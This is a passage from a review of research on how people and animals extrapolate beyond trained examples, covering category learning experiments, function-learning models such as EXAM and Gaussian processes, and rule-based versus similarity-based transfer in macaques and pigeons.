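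The Alphas were much closer. With each dimension scaled from −1 to 1, the square in the middle of the corner is on average 1.67 units from the Alphas and 3 units from the Betas, or five steps and nine steps on the seven-by-seven grid. Shifting attention between size and lightness can't reverse this, because a small light square is about the same size as one pair of Alphas and about as light as the other pair, but differs from the Betas in both.

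The group average would have hidden how people split over the nine squares in the corner. Nine people called at least six of them Beta, one called five Beta, and the other 20 called no more than three Beta, so the average share of Beta responses must be between 22% and 54%. An exemplar model can produce an average in that range by predicting that every learner is undecided, but only one person was. Guessing doesn't explain the split either, because about half of people guessing at random would call four or five of the squares Beta.

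Conaway and Kurtz checked this in a follow-up with a larger grid, where people also classified squares in three more distant corners, outside the trained range on one or both dimensions. Eight of 30 people classified the squares in the original empty corner as Betas. These eight also answered consistently in the distant corners, but their answers there were much the same as everyone else's, so those answers show only that the eight weren't guessing.

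Perhaps these people had learned to see a new feature, such as whether size and lightness match, which made the small light squares resemble the Betas. In a test of this idea, another 31 people classified squares and then rated how similar pairs of them were. Fourteen extended Beta into the corner, but only two of the 14 rated the corner squares as more similar to the Betas than to the Alphas. Most of the other 12 chose a category whose members they rated as less similar to the new squares. This is strong evidence against models that use one measure of similarity for every task, though people may judge similarity differently when they compare two squares side by side than when they label one.

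The full exclusive-or structure is harder to learn than the partial one. In Conaway and Kurtz's (2015) *A Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity to Exemplars*, a comparison group of 30 people trained on all four corners. Eleven of them responded more or less at random in the transfer phase, despite 81% accuracy in the last block of training. Yet nearly a third of the group trained on the partial structure produced the full pattern without being taught it.

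### DIVA: classifying by reconstruction

Conaway and Kurtz chose this design because a model called DIVA (short for "divergent autoencoder") had predicted the split. DIVA is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. A shared hidden layer recodes an item's features, and each category has its own output channel that rebuilds the features from that code. After each training item, the network adjusts its weights to reduce the error in the correct category's channel. When it classifies a new item, it favours the category whose channel rebuilds the item with the smaller error.

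A simplified version shows how this can separate similarity from classification. Suppose −1 stands for small or dark, 1 stands for large or light, and the hidden layer keeps only the size. The Alpha channel has to rebuild both small dark and large light squares, so it learns to make lightness equal to size. The Beta channel is trained only on large dark squares, so it could learn either to make lightness the opposite of size or to return a large dark square whatever the input. The table gives the squared error for each possibility.

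| Square | Alpha channel | Beta channel that reverses size | Beta channel that always returns a large dark square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dark (Alpha) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Large light (Alpha) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Large dark (Beta) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Small light (untrained) | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The two Beta channels produce the same errors on every trained square but lead to opposite answers in the empty corner. DIVA's random starting weights and the order of the training items determine which kind of solution it reaches, so simulated learners with identical settings can split into two groups, as people did.

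In the 2015 simulations, ALCOVE, the exemplar model that learns what to attend to, produced no learners who extended Beta at any setting. The DIVA setting that best matched the experiment produced eight in 30, but it also produced five learners who failed to master the categories, compared with one in the experiment.

DIVA's prediction is also fairly imprecise. In 2015, Conaway and Kurtz found that it extended Beta most often with low learning rates and large starting weights. In their 2017 simulations, it did so most often with high learning rates and small to moderate starting weights. So the model explains how a split can occur better than it explains why the proportion of people who complete the pattern is about a third.

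### Learning during the test

In 2022, Robert Nosofsky and Mingjia Hu repeated and extended the experiment with the distant corners, and offered an explanation that did not rely on DIVA. It started from the idea that people may keep learning during the transfer phase, even without feedback, because they remember their own answers. Zaki and Nosofsky had already used this idea in *A high-distortion enhancement effect in the prototype-learning paradigm* to explain dot-pattern results that seemed to show people had stored a prototype.

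An exemplar model can include the influence of a person's earlier answers by storing each test item under the label the person gave it, with a strength that fades over later trials. Suppose the trained squares are so far from a small light square that their summed similarity to it is only 0.02 for Alpha and 0.01 for Beta. The person then has a one in three chance of answering Beta. If they do, the model stores that square as a Beta. When a neighbouring square appears, that memory might add 0.15 to Beta's total, which raises the chance of another Beta to 0.16/0.18, or 89%. If the first answer was Alpha, the chance of another Alpha is 94%. Everyone in this example starts with the same memories and bias, but most end up answering consistently, and a substantial minority consistently choose Beta, the farther category.

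Conaway and Kurtz had considered this explanation and doubted it. Their participants had learned the training squares almost perfectly before a fairly short test, and some of those who extended Beta had called the first square in the corner Alpha. Switching from Alpha to Beta is unlikely in the example above, but it is also odd for someone who follows a fixed rule.

Nosofsky and Hu found that either learning during the test or a mixture of people following different rules could explain the original experiment's results. In their models, each rule used boundaries at right angles to the size and lightness axes. For example, the rule "large and dark means Beta, anything else means Alpha" puts the empty corner in Alpha. The rule "small and dark, or large and light, means Alpha, anything else means Beta" puts it in Beta.

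The answers in the distant corners were harder to explain. Exemplar models could not account for them, even with learning during the test, and neither could the mixture of rules. A mixed model, in which some people followed rules while others relied on examples and kept learning during the test, fitted very well, and much better than DIVA. Without the learning, it fitted Nosofsky and Hu's data much worse, because it could not account for the people who gave unexpected answers in the distant corners. Removing the learning made little difference to the fit for Conaway and Kurtz's earlier follow-up, where fewer people had given such answers.

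This weakens the case for DIVA, which has to use the same settings to produce both the split in the empty corner and the right answers everywhere else. But Nosofsky and Hu built the mixture to explain results that were already known, and they present it as a proof of concept. The mixture doesn't explain why one person follows a rule and another relies on examples, although McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues suggest in *Individual differences in learning and transfer* that such tendencies are stable.

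Counting each person's answers avoids the problem with group averages, but the counts may not show how the person arrived at those answers. Someone who called all nine corner squares Beta may have followed a rule, or may have guessed once and stuck with it. The order of the test items could help separate these explanations. If people rely on memory of their earlier answers, a person's first answer in the corner should influence the next ones, especially for neighbouring squares that appear soon afterwards. An experimenter could also test each person on only one corner square. There would then be no earlier corner answers to learn from, so any remaining preference for Beta across the group would have to come from training.

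### CAL: rules from contrast

CAL, the model by Schlegelmilch and colleagues, explains the split through differences in how strongly people contrast the categories. When an item turns out to be an Alpha, similarity moves a value at a difference δ on the same dimension towards Alpha, and contrast moves it towards Beta. Before the model allows for attention and earlier learning, the two changes are

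similarity: exp(−δ²/(2σ²))

contrast: 1 − exp(−δ²/(2σ²))

where each dimension runs from 0 to 1 and σ is the width of the gradient. With a σ of 0.17, a value half the range away gets 1% of the full change towards Alpha and 99% of the full change towards Beta. With a σ of 0.6, it gets 71% and 29%. A narrow gradient therefore produces strong beliefs about values that the learner has not seen with the current label.

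For the squares, suppose a learner with a narrow gradient comes to expect that large means Beta and small means Alpha. This works for dark squares but fails for large light ones, which are Alphas. CAL keeps the rule but learns to reverse it for light squares. If the reversal carries over to small light squares, "small means Alpha" becomes "small means Beta", and the model classifies the squares in the empty corner as Betas. A learner with a wide gradient has only weak expectations about size, so the model is less likely to learn a reversal.

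Schlegelmilch and colleagues simulated 3,000 learners who differed in the width of the gradient, how readily they learned reversals, and how strongly they memorised items. About 37% of the simulated learners extended Beta into the corner, compared with 27% to 45% of people in the three experiments. This agreement depends partly on the range of widths the researchers chose. Very narrow gradients reduced the number of Beta answers, because a reversal learned for one shade hardly spread to the next. Nosofsky and Hu didn't include CAL in their comparison because they learned of its application to this task only after submitting their paper.

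CAL makes an unusual prediction about individuals. In its simulations of learning with a single dimension, narrow gradients produce a peak shift, as if the learner went by similarity, and wide gradients produce steadily rising responses, as if the learner followed a rule. With the squares, narrow gradients make a learner more likely to complete the pattern. So people who seem to go by similarity when judging hues should more often ignore it when judging squares. If people instead have a general preference for rules or for examples, the same people should look rule-like in both tasks. Giving both tasks to the same participants would test this.

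### One item, two answers

CAL's reversals draw on research into knowledge partitioning, in which people master a difficult task by dividing it into parts and learning each separately. *Competing Strategies in Categorization* (Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths, 2000) describes an example among experienced bush-fire commanders. Fires tend to spread with the wind and uphill, and these tendencies conflict when a light wind blows downhill. In that case, the commanders expected a fire to follow the wind if they had to bring it under control. But they expected a physically identical fire to go uphill against the wind when they were told it was a back burn, which firefighters light to deprive the main fire of fuel. Predicting from the type of fire usually works, because the two types tend to occur in different conditions.

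Lewandowsky and colleagues showed novices a diagram of how wind and slope interact. Those who saw it from the start adopted the more complex strategy, but those who had already learned a simpler, imperfect shortcut kept using it. How a person handles an unfamiliar case may therefore depend on which partial solution they found first.

Yang and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Knowledge partitioning in categorization*, produced partitioning in the laboratory with a context cue that didn't predict the category but showed which part of the boundary was relevant. For example, items between 3 and 7 might belong to A and all others to B. In training, items around 3 appear on a red background and items around 7 on a green one. A person could learn "above 3 is A" for red and "below 7 is A" for green, and would then call a new item at 9 an A on red and a B on green.

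Many of Yang and Lewandowsky's participants learned separate strategies in this way, and what they knew in one context didn't affect their answers in the other. This matters for extrapolation because a person may know enough to classify a distant item correctly and still not use that knowledge in the context where the item appears. ALCOVE couldn't reproduce the participants' behaviour, so the researchers turned to ATRIUM, which can apply different rules to different items. David Sewell and Stephan Lewandowsky continued this line of research in 2011.

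### Alternating and ring-shaped categories

Simple sequences can have the same effect as the missing corner. In *Human generalization of an alternating category structure*, Wetzel and Kurtz trained people on items whose labels alternated along a dimension in the order A A B B A A B B, then tested them on items beyond the last B. The nearest examples were Bs, so a model based on stored examples should favour B. A person who has learned only where the last boundary lies should also answer B. But a large proportion of participants continued the alternation and answered A.

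*On the Generalization of Simple Alternating Category Structures* (Kurtz and Wetzel, 2021) reports three experiments on such categories. These categories are also a useful test for DIVA and CAL, because both models explain the missing corner by a relation between two dimensions. A series that varies on one dimension has no such relation, so neither explanation applies without changes. People might notice the alternation, and perhaps also the width of each region. Testing a longer range beyond the training items would show whether they switch back to B after the right number of As or expect only one more change.

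An empty region can also lie in the middle of the trained items. Glass and Kurtz (2024), in *Do People Know More Than Exemplar Models Would Predict?*, taught people categories based on two concentric rings. If the items are evenly spaced, both rings have their average at the centre, so a model with one prototype per category can't tell them apart. The centre is inside the convex hull of both categories, yet it may be far from every example. Glass and Kurtz tested new items matched for similarity to the trained ones, so differences in people's answers can show whether they have learned the shape of the ring or only particular items on it.

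### Realistic scenes

Rahman, Newton and Wammes (2026), in *Gist-first Learning Facilitates Category Abstraction Across GAN-generated Scene Space*, applied this kind of test to pictures of apartment interiors. They used a generative adversarial network, which turns lists of numbers into realistic images, and chose scenes from a plane in the space of those numbers. People learned to categorise scenes from the innermost part of the plane. The transfer phase included new scenes from that part, from further out on the plane, and from a different area of the space. "Outside" the training region here means outside it in the network's space, where distances need not match how different the rooms look to people.

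One group trained mostly on easy scenes, while another saw many more scenes near the category boundary. The group with easier training learned better, even on the hardest scenes, of which the other group had seen three times as many. It also generalised better to scenes further out and to scenes from the other area, but not to new scenes within the trained region, so a test of interpolation alone would not have shown this advantage. Rahman and colleagues suggest that easy examples helped people learn the broad distinction between the categories, which they could then apply elsewhere.

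### Categories that change over time

Most category experiments keep the categories fixed, but real categories can change over time, as phones have by becoming smaller and more complex. In *Anticipating changes*, Navarro and Perfors (2012) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which two categories contained the same 100 line lengths in different orders. People still classified 76% of the lines correctly. Standard prototype and exemplar models, which ignore the order of the examples, could not exceed 55% with any settings. Versions that gave more weight to recent examples did much better.

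Giving more weight to recent items lets a learner follow a change but not anticipate it. Navarro and Perfors therefore tested 59 people on categories that rose steadily. On each of 100 trials, people saw a cartoon object floating above the ground and predicted whether it would flash red or blue. The colour depended on whether the object was above a boundary that rose by one unit per trial. New objects were therefore often higher than any the person had seen, although people got feedback after every answer. They classified 76% of the higher category correctly and 61% of the lower one.

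A learner who only follows the change will do badly on the lower category. Suppose the learner keeps an average for each category and moves it a quarter of the way towards each new member. If each category appears every second trial, its members rise by two units between appearances, and its average settles six units below the latest member. Both averages are then too low, so the midpoint between them is too low as well, and new members of the lower category look as if they belong to the higher one.

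The model that best matched people's answers gave more weight to recent items and then shifted both averages upwards by about 4.4 units. This shift is a form of extrapolation, but it was slightly too small to make up for the lag. A model that fitted a straight line to each category's past heights came close to the ideal strategy but described people less well. People seem to have expected the rise to continue, but by less than the evidence justified. Most individuals showed the same imbalance between the two categories, so the average fairly describes what a typical person did in this experiment, unlike in the one with the missing corner.

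## How do people continue a relationship between two quantities?

In function learning, people predict one quantity from another, such as an exam score from hours of study. This tests extrapolation more directly than the task with steadily rising objects, where people could only predict red or blue. Someone who has only seen scores between 40 and 60 can still predict a score of 80, which isn't the answer to any stored example.

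In 1963, J. D. Carroll used extrapolation to distinguish two accounts of learning. A person who stores pairs of inputs and outputs, and answers a new input with the output of the nearest stored input, should never give an answer outside the range of the trained outputs. Someone who has worked out the rule should do so whenever the rule gives a value outside that range.

### Three curves

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, asked 108 students to learn how an unknown substance affects people's level of arousal. On each trial, a bar on a scale from 0 to 100 showed the amount of the substance. The student filled in a second bar, on a scale from 0 to 250, to predict the arousal, and then saw the correct answer on a third. Training lasted 200 trials and used only amounts between 30 and 70. The arousal followed one of three functions, depending on the group:

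- linear: y = 2.2x + 30
- exponential: a curve that rises towards 200, but more and more slowly
- quadratic: y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, which rises to a peak at 50 and then falls

The transfer phase used 45 new amounts: 15 inside the trained range, 15 below it and 15 above it.

DeLosh and colleagues found that the number of different amounts students saw made no reliable difference to learning or to extrapolation. Some students saw 8 amounts 25 times each, others saw 20 amounts 10 times each, and the rest saw 50 amounts 4 times each. The researchers had thought that students who saw more amounts might extrapolate better, because they would look for a rule instead of memorising a few often-repeated pairs.

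By the end of training, people's answers were off by 2.4 units on average. For new amounts, they were off by 3.2 inside the trained range and by more outside it. Outside the range, people still gave answers far beyond any they had learned, and these followed the general shape of each function. On average, answers were too low at both ends of the linear function and too high at both ends of the other two.

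A preference for straight lines explains the answers that were too high. The exponential and quadratic functions both bend downwards, so a straight line continued from either edge of the trained range runs above the curve. In the quadratic group, the trained answers lay between 177 and 210, and the correct answer for the most extreme amounts, 1 and 99, was 10. A straight line with the curve's slope at the edge of training would reach 80 at those amounts. Of the 36 students in this group, 29 extrapolated in both directions, and their answers averaged 63 at the low end and 81 at the high end.

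The errors on the linear function are harder to explain, since a preference for straight lines should have made people accurate. The response bar ended at 250 and the function reaches 248, so people had almost no room to overestimate at the top. At the bottom, they may have expected zero substance to cause zero arousal, but the function gives 30. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *A rational model of function learning*, cite evidence that people tend to expect rising lines that pass through zero. That expectation can't be the whole explanation, because DeLosh had also found answers that were too low with a decreasing line.

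Of the other seven students in the quadratic group, five extrapolated towards small amounts but not large ones, and two kept to answers they had already learned. Their answers inside the trained range did not indicate how they would answer outside it.

In a second experiment, 24 students learned how a hormone affected the height of plants. The instructions told them only to learn each pair of hormone amount and plant height, without mentioning that the two were related. The students extrapolated the quadratic function as far as the earlier group had, and made the same errors.

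### Stored examples and a straight line

DeLosh and colleagues first tried to explain these results with ALM, a network that extends ALCOVE from categories to functions. ALM has an input unit for each possible amount and an output unit for each possible answer. An amount activates the input units for that amount and nearby ones, and feedback strengthens their connections to the output unit for the correct answer. The model's prediction is an average of the possible answers, weighted by how active their output units are.

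The network's answers flatten out beyond the training data because of this average. An amount of 99 never appeared in training, so it can activate only connections learned for amounts near 70, which lead to answers near 177. A weighted average of trained answers can't lie outside their range. ALM can go slightly further because it also spreads activation to neighbouring answers, but none of the gradient widths that DeLosh and colleagues tried brought it close to people's responses.

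They therefore proposed EXAM, the extrapolation-association model, which learns in much the same way but answers differently. It matches the new input x to a trained input xᵢ, recalls the output m(xᵢ), and uses the neighbouring pairs to work out a slope:

answer = m(xᵢ) + (x − xᵢ)·[m(xᵢ₊₁) − m(xᵢ₋₁)] / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)

At the edge of the training range, where one neighbour is missing, EXAM calculates the slope from the last two training pairs. For the students who saw eight amounts of the quadratic function, these pairs were an amount of 64 with an answer of 194 and an amount of 69.5 with an answer of 178. The slope is (178 − 194)/(69.5 − 64), or about −2.9. For an amount of 99, EXAM therefore predicts 178 − 2.9 × 29.5, or about 92. ALM would predict a value near 178, and the correct answer is 10.

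EXAM stores examples rather than a rule during training, and draws a line through them only when one is needed to answer a question. ATRIUM instead has a rule module and an exemplar module, each of which produces an answer.

DeLosh and colleagues fitted each model to the last 50 training trials and then used it to predict the transfer phase. A model that learned polynomial rules recovered the linear and quadratic functions, so it could not explain people's systematic errors. EXAM came closest overall, though it did less well at the low end of the linear function, where it needed slow learning to produce answers that were too low. With slow learning, the network learns the answers at the edge of training less completely, because those amounts have trained neighbours on only one side, and this makes the slope too shallow. When the researchers used the same settings for all three functions,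 EXAM continued the line. McDaniel and Busemeyer (2005) compared a wider set of models in *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation*, also considering which functions people find hard to learn, and again favoured EXAM.

However, people can sometimes continue a curve, which EXAM can't do. Bott and Heit found in 2004 that people could extrapolate a repeating function, much as people in the alternating-category experiments continued the alternation.

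### Several lines at once

Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke proposed a model called POLE in *Population of Linear Experts* (2004). The model assumes that people divide a complex function into parts, like the bush-fire commanders who treated two types of fire differently. POLE starts with a set of straight lines and learns which line to use for which inputs. It can approximate a curve with short lines, and outside the data it can continue one of them.

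POLE and EXAM make different predictions when two lines could both apply. Suppose the training pairs follow y = x for inputs below 40 and y = x + 30 for inputs above 60. At 50, the first line gives 50 and the second gives 80. EXAM predicts a single typical answer, while POLE predicts that a person could answer 50 on some trials and 80 on others. Kalish and colleagues trained people on two parallel lines with a gap between them, and in the gap many people gave some answers that matched one line and some that matched the other.

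This is interpolation, and POLE has done less well at extrapolation. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2009 study by McDaniel and others in which POLE's extrapolations differed from people's.

### Gaussian processes

Lucas and colleagues asked what a learner ought to predict, given some expectations about functions and a few observations. Their answer uses Gaussian process regression, in which a kernel k(x, x′) describes how strongly the learner expects the outputs for two inputs to go together. A common choice is the radial kernel,

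k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2λ²))

which has the same Gaussian shape as some generalisation gradients. The width λ determines how far an observation's influence reaches. If the learner expects an output of zero before seeing any data, the best prediction for a new input, known as the posterior mean, is

m(x) = w₁·k(x, x₁) + … + wₙ·k(x, xₙ), with w = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y

Here y lists the training outputs, K is a table of the kernel values for every pair of training inputs, σ² is the amount of noise in the outputs, and I is the identity matrix, so σ²I adds the noise to K's diagonal. Without noise, these weights make the curve pass through every training point.

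Suppose the learner has seen an output of 1 for an input of 1 and an output of 2 for an input of 2, with no noise. With a radial kernel and a λ of 1, the kernel value between the two inputs is 0.61. The weights must satisfy w₁ + 0.61w₂ = 1 and 0.61w₁ + w₂ = 2, so w₁ is −0.34 and w₂ is 2.20. For an input of 4, the kernel values are 0.01 and 0.14, so the prediction is only 0.29.

The linear kernel, k(x, x′) = 1 + x·x′, gives the equations 2w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 and 3w₁ + 5w₂ = 2, so the weights are w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1. For an input of 4, the kernel values are 5 and 9, so the prediction is −1 × 5 + 1 × 9 = 4. The table also shows the uncertainty of the radial prediction as a standard deviation.

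| Input | Radial kernel | Uncertainty with the radial kernel | Linear kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.65 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 0.74 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 5 |

The two kernels give nearly the same predictions between the training points. Beyond them, the radial prediction soon returns to zero, the value the learner expected before seeing any data, while the linear prediction continues the line. With a larger λ, the radial prediction would follow the trend farther but still eventually return to zero.

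The linear kernel gives the same answers as a learner who considers every possible straight line and updates the lines' probabilities by Bayes' rule. Lucas and colleagues show that every kernel corresponds in the same way to a set of expectations about functions. They conclude that rules and similarity are two views of one solution. The mathematics is right, but the conclusion requires an unusual meaning of "similarity". Under the linear kernel, an input of 2 has a similarity of 5 to itself and 21 to an input of 10. This kind of similarity lets the kernel extrapolate, and exemplar models don't use it.

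Lucas and colleagues modelled people by combining four kernels, one each for rising lines, falling lines, quadratic curves and other smooth functions. They set the kernels' prior odds at 8, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 respectively, guided by how easily people learn each kind of function. Because these odds already favour straight lines, the model doesn't explain why people prefer them.

This model fitted people's extrapolations of the quadratic function poorly, with a correlation of 0.51. Lucas and colleagues then let different data points belong to different relationships, as POLE does, and the correlation rose to 0.96, perhaps because the new model could treat the rising and falling halves of the curve as two lines. The new model also reproduced the double answers in Kalish and colleagues' experiments. For the three functions that DeLosh and colleagues used, its correlations with people's answers were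 between 0.96 and 1.00, about as high as EXAM's. It used the same settings throughout, whereas EXAM had separate settings fitted to each function. But correlation is a lenient test of extrapolation, because a model whose answers are all 50 units below people's can still correlate perfectly with them.

### The preference for straight lines

People's preference for straight lines, especially rising ones, also appears during learning. According to Busemeyer et al.'s *Learning Functional Relations*, people learn increasing functions faster than decreasing ones. When each learner's answers become the next learner's training data, the functions mostly drift towards a rising line. In *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, Byun found that people tended to rely on their prior knowledge of the subject when they extrapolated, even after learning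 a different function very well.

EXAM, POLE and the Gaussian process model explain the preference for straight lines differently. In EXAM, the preference is part of how people answer, so no amount of training should make them continue a curve. In POLE, it comes from the lines that people have available. In the Gaussian process model, it is an expectation that enough evidence can overturn, so this model fits Bott and Heit's finding more easily.

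A learner could also combine simple expectations. Adding a linear kernel to a periodic one, which describes a repeating wave, produces a wave around a rising line, and multiplying them produces a wave that grows. *Précis for “Towards a unifying theory of generalization”* (Schulz, 2018) summarises eight experiments that tested whether people combine linear, periodic and radial kernels in this way. When people chose between several continuations of a curve, they tended to prefer those from the combined kernels. This held even when the curve came from a more flexible kernel not built from these parts, so people were not simply reading the data accurately. In another experiment, people drew their own continuations through a cloud of dots, and the combined kernels described the drawings best, especially beyond the data.

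### Uncertainty beyond the data

In the table, the radial kernel's uncertainty grows with distance from the training points and then levels off. With a linear kernel and noisy data, the uncertainty would keep growing, because a small error in the slope causes larger errors in predictions further out. If people reason in either way, they should be less confident when they extrapolate.

The evidence that people track their uncertainty when they extrapolate is mostly indirect. Schulz describes experiments in which people searched a grid for high rewards, where neighbouring squares had similar rewards. Of 27 models, the one that best predicted their choices estimated each square's reward with a Gaussian process and added a bonus for uncertainty. People therefore seem to keep track of how little they know about squares far from those they have tried. But choosing an uncertain square is not the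 same as doubting an extrapolated answer, so a more direct test would ask people for a range around each prediction. Further from the examples, the ranges should level off if people use something like a radial kernel, and keep widening if they expect a straight line.

The same experiments suggest that people generalise over shorter distances than the rewards warranted, since the λ that best fitted their choices was smaller than the one the researchers used to create the rewards. In Schulz's simulations this was often harmless and sometimes helped, because a learner can recover from generalising too little with more data, but continues to do badly if it generalises too much.

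### Do the same people look for rules in other tasks?

McDaniel and colleagues tested whether the way people extrapolate a function predicts how they learn categories. Herzog and Goldwater (2025) reused their task as part of a larger set of tasks in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*. Participants learned how much of one invented element a Martian organism releases after absorbing a given amount of another. The function was V-shaped, with its lowest point at an input of 100. Training used inputs from 81 to 119, with correct answers from about 12 to 51. The transfer phase extended to inputs of 50 and 150, where the correct answer was about 120.

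Of the 71 people who learned the training pairs well enough, 43 counted as exemplar learners because their answers stayed fairly flat for inputs outside the trained range. Another 16 continued the V, and the remaining 12 produced a zigzag, as if the function changed direction every 20 units. A zigzag fits the training data as well as the V does, and Herzog and Goldwater counted both groups as rule learners. Someone can therefore extrapolate by a rule without ever giving an answer outside the range of answers seen in training.

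McDaniel and colleagues found that people who abstracted the function also tended to find the rule in an unrelated task. Herzog and Goldwater found the same tendency in two category tasks. In one, people sorted pairs of shapes, which belonged together if they matched in form or colour. In the other, they sorted nonsense words by the last letter. People could learn the training items in either task by finding the rule or memorising the items, and their answers to new items showed which they had done. Being a rule learner on the function task correlated 0.40 with being one on the shape task and 0.32 on the word task.

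These are moderate correlations. If each task divided people into two equal groups, a correlation of 0.40 would put about 63% of them in the same group both times, compared with 50% by chance. The task also matters, since 44% of people used the rule for the shapes but only 25% did for the words. So a person's approach to functions is related to their approach to categories, but it's a poor basis for predicting what one individual will do.

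Rule learners don't seem to be simply people with better working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. McDaniel and colleagues found that rule learners had more of it, but Herzog and Goldwater found almost no relationship, with a correlation of 0.03 between their overall measures of strategy and working memory. *Individual differences in category learning* (Little and McDaniel, 2014) also found no link in the two category tasks. Herzog and Goldwater cite studies of university exams in which rule learners did better than exemplar learners on questions that applied the material to new cases, and equally well on familiar ones. In a dissertation, *Individual Differences in Function Learning*, rule learners did better on questions about a text in one experiment but not in the next.

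The label "exemplar learner" may cover several kinds of people. Herzog and Goldwater asked 44 participants how they had approached the shapes, and 17 said they had looked for a rule without finding one. Others may find a rule but fail to apply it. Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, had 511 people predict the accelerating decline of bacteria cultures and then choose the matching curve from six graphs. More than a third of those who looked like exemplar learners from their predictions chose the right one. Guessing would succeed one time in six, and a second experiment indicated that lucky guesses did not explain the result.

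Said and Fischer conclude that these people had learned the rule but did not use it. However, someone who had memorised only the training pairs could also have picked the graph that passed through them. A test could rule this out by asking people to choose between graphs that are identical over the trained range and differ only beyond it.

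## Do animals form rules, and do they generalise as far as people?

Researchers can ask people which rule they have learned, but with animals they must infer it from responses to new items. In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland gave pigeons food for pecking at photographs that contained a person. The people differed in age, clothing and position, and other objects partly hid some of them. The pigeons came to peck much more at photographs with people than at those without, even when they had never seen the photographs.

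The birds must have done more than memorise each photograph, but they may not have had a rule or any idea of what a person is. The new photographs were of the same general kind as the old ones, so the birds could have judged them by their resemblance to remembered pictures. *Visual Categorization*, a commentary on research with monkeys, points out that two learners can be equally accurate and still divide the visual world differently. To tell whether a learner is using resemblance or a rule, researchers need new items for which the two give different answers.

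Animals seem to expect members of a category to look alike. *Categorization* (Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues, 2016) describes three macaques that learned two categories of shapes. Each category had six typical members and two exceptions that looked as if they belonged to the other category. One monkey was still putting the exceptions in the wrong category after 60,000 trials, but the other two eventually learned them. In a similar task, pigeons and people made the same mistake at first and overcame it with practice. Smith and colleagues argue that expecting a family resemblance usually works in nature, where one eagle looks much like another.

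### Two structures and two learning systems

Many experiments that try to separate rules from resemblance use striped discs, which vary in the tilt and fineness of their stripes. In a rule-based structure, one dimension determines the category, so fine stripes might mean A and coarse ones B. In an information-integration structure, the boundary between the categories is diagonal, so the learner has to combine tilt with fineness. This combination is hard to put into words because tilt and fineness have no common unit.

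The information-integration structure is the rule-based one rotated by 45 degrees. Smith, Berg and colleagues explain in *Implicit and Explicit Categorization* that this rotation does not change the similarity within categories or the separation between them. A learner that takes in each disc as a whole should therefore find the two structures equally difficult, while one that can attend to one dimension at a time should find the rule-based structure easier.

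In 1998, Gregory Ashby and colleagues proposed a theory called COVIS ("Competition between Verbal and Implicit Systems"), in which people learn the two structures with different brain systems. The explicit system tests rules one at a time, holds the current rule in working memory, and depends partly on the prefrontal cortex. The implicit system gradually associates regions of perceptual space with responses. It depends on the striatum, deep in the brain, where reward strengthens the connections that led to a correct response.

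COVIS predicts that a rule such as "fine stripes mean A" will apply at any tilt, but that an association will cover only the region where the person learned it. Casale, Roeder and Ashby (2012) tested this in *Analogical transfer in perceptual categorization* by training people in one part of the stimulus space and testing them in another. In all three experiments, people transferred the rule-based categories almost perfectly but showed no evidence of transferring the information-integration ones.

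Soto and Ashby (2019), in *Novel representations that support rule-based categorization*, list evidence that rule-based learning depends less on immediate feedback and transfers more easily to new response buttons, which also fits the theory. In their own experiment, they blended photographs of unfamiliar faces to create artificial dimensions, which people can't normally attend to separately. They therefore expected people without earlier practice on these dimensions to transfer poorly, but those people did about as well as people who had already had three sessions of practice, and as well as people who sorted faces by gender or emotion.

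Soto and Ashby suggest that people form the dimensions a rule needs while they are learning the categories, and a further experiment supported this. If they are right, it is harder to predict which categories people will learn with the explicit system.

People's rules also have limits. Edmunds, Inkster and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of cross-modality analogical transfer in perceptual categorization*, trained people to categorise pictures and then tested them on sounds with the same abstract category structure. People did not transfer what they had learned, whether the categories followed a simple rule or required combining information across dimensions.

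### Primates and pigeons

Smith and colleagues compared several species on the striped discs. The primates in the table learned both structures, in one order or the other.

| Learners | Rule-based | Information-integration | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 97% correct | 83% correct | Last 100 of 600 trials |
| 6 macaques | 91% | 78% | Last 1,000 of 6,000 trials |
| 4 capuchin monkeys | 84% | 69% | End of training |

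The macaques needed far more practice than people but, like people, found the rule-based structure easier. In the first 1,000 trials of their second task, macaques learning the rule-based structure got 92% right, while those learning the information-integration structure got 65%. Most of the macaques relied mainly on one dimension even when the category boundary was diagonal and this earned them less food. A learner therefore doesn't need language to favour a single dimension.

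Pigeons learned both structures equally quickly. Smith and colleagues suggest that pigeons may show what category learning was like in early vertebrates, before primates developed a stronger tendency to separate dimensions, but a handful of species is weak evidence for this. Pigeons can learn over many sessions to focus on one dimension, although doing so gave them no advantage here.

### Transfer to an untrained region

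In 2015, David Smith and colleagues gave macaques and people a version of the transfer test. Both species stayed highly accurate when the rule-based discs came from an untrained region, but their accuracy fell when the information-integration discs did. However, both species received feedback throughout, so some of the apparent transfer could have been fast relearning.

Zakrzewski, Church and Smith removed this help in *The transfer of category knowledge by Macaques (Macaca mulatta) and humans* (2018). They occasionally mixed discs from the untrained region in with the familiar ones and never rewarded answers to them directly. People still transferred the rule flawlessly, but the two monkeys did not. Two monkeys are too few to show what macaques in general can do, but the result makes the earlier success look less like human rule use.

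Pigeons did better than their learning speeds suggested. In *Testing analogical rule transfer in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Qadri, Ashby and colleagues trained four birds on each structure. One bird failed to learn the rule-based categories. The others averaged 31 sessions on the rule-based structure and 28 on the information-integration one. The birds then classified discs from an untrained region. Every answer earned food, so the birds could not learn the right answers during the test.

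The three rule-based birds got 64%, 64% and 81% of these discs right. The four information-integration birds got 32%, 42%, 46% and 47%, where guessing would give 50%. This resembles the pattern in people, though two of the three rule-based birds were much less accurate than they had been on familiar discs.

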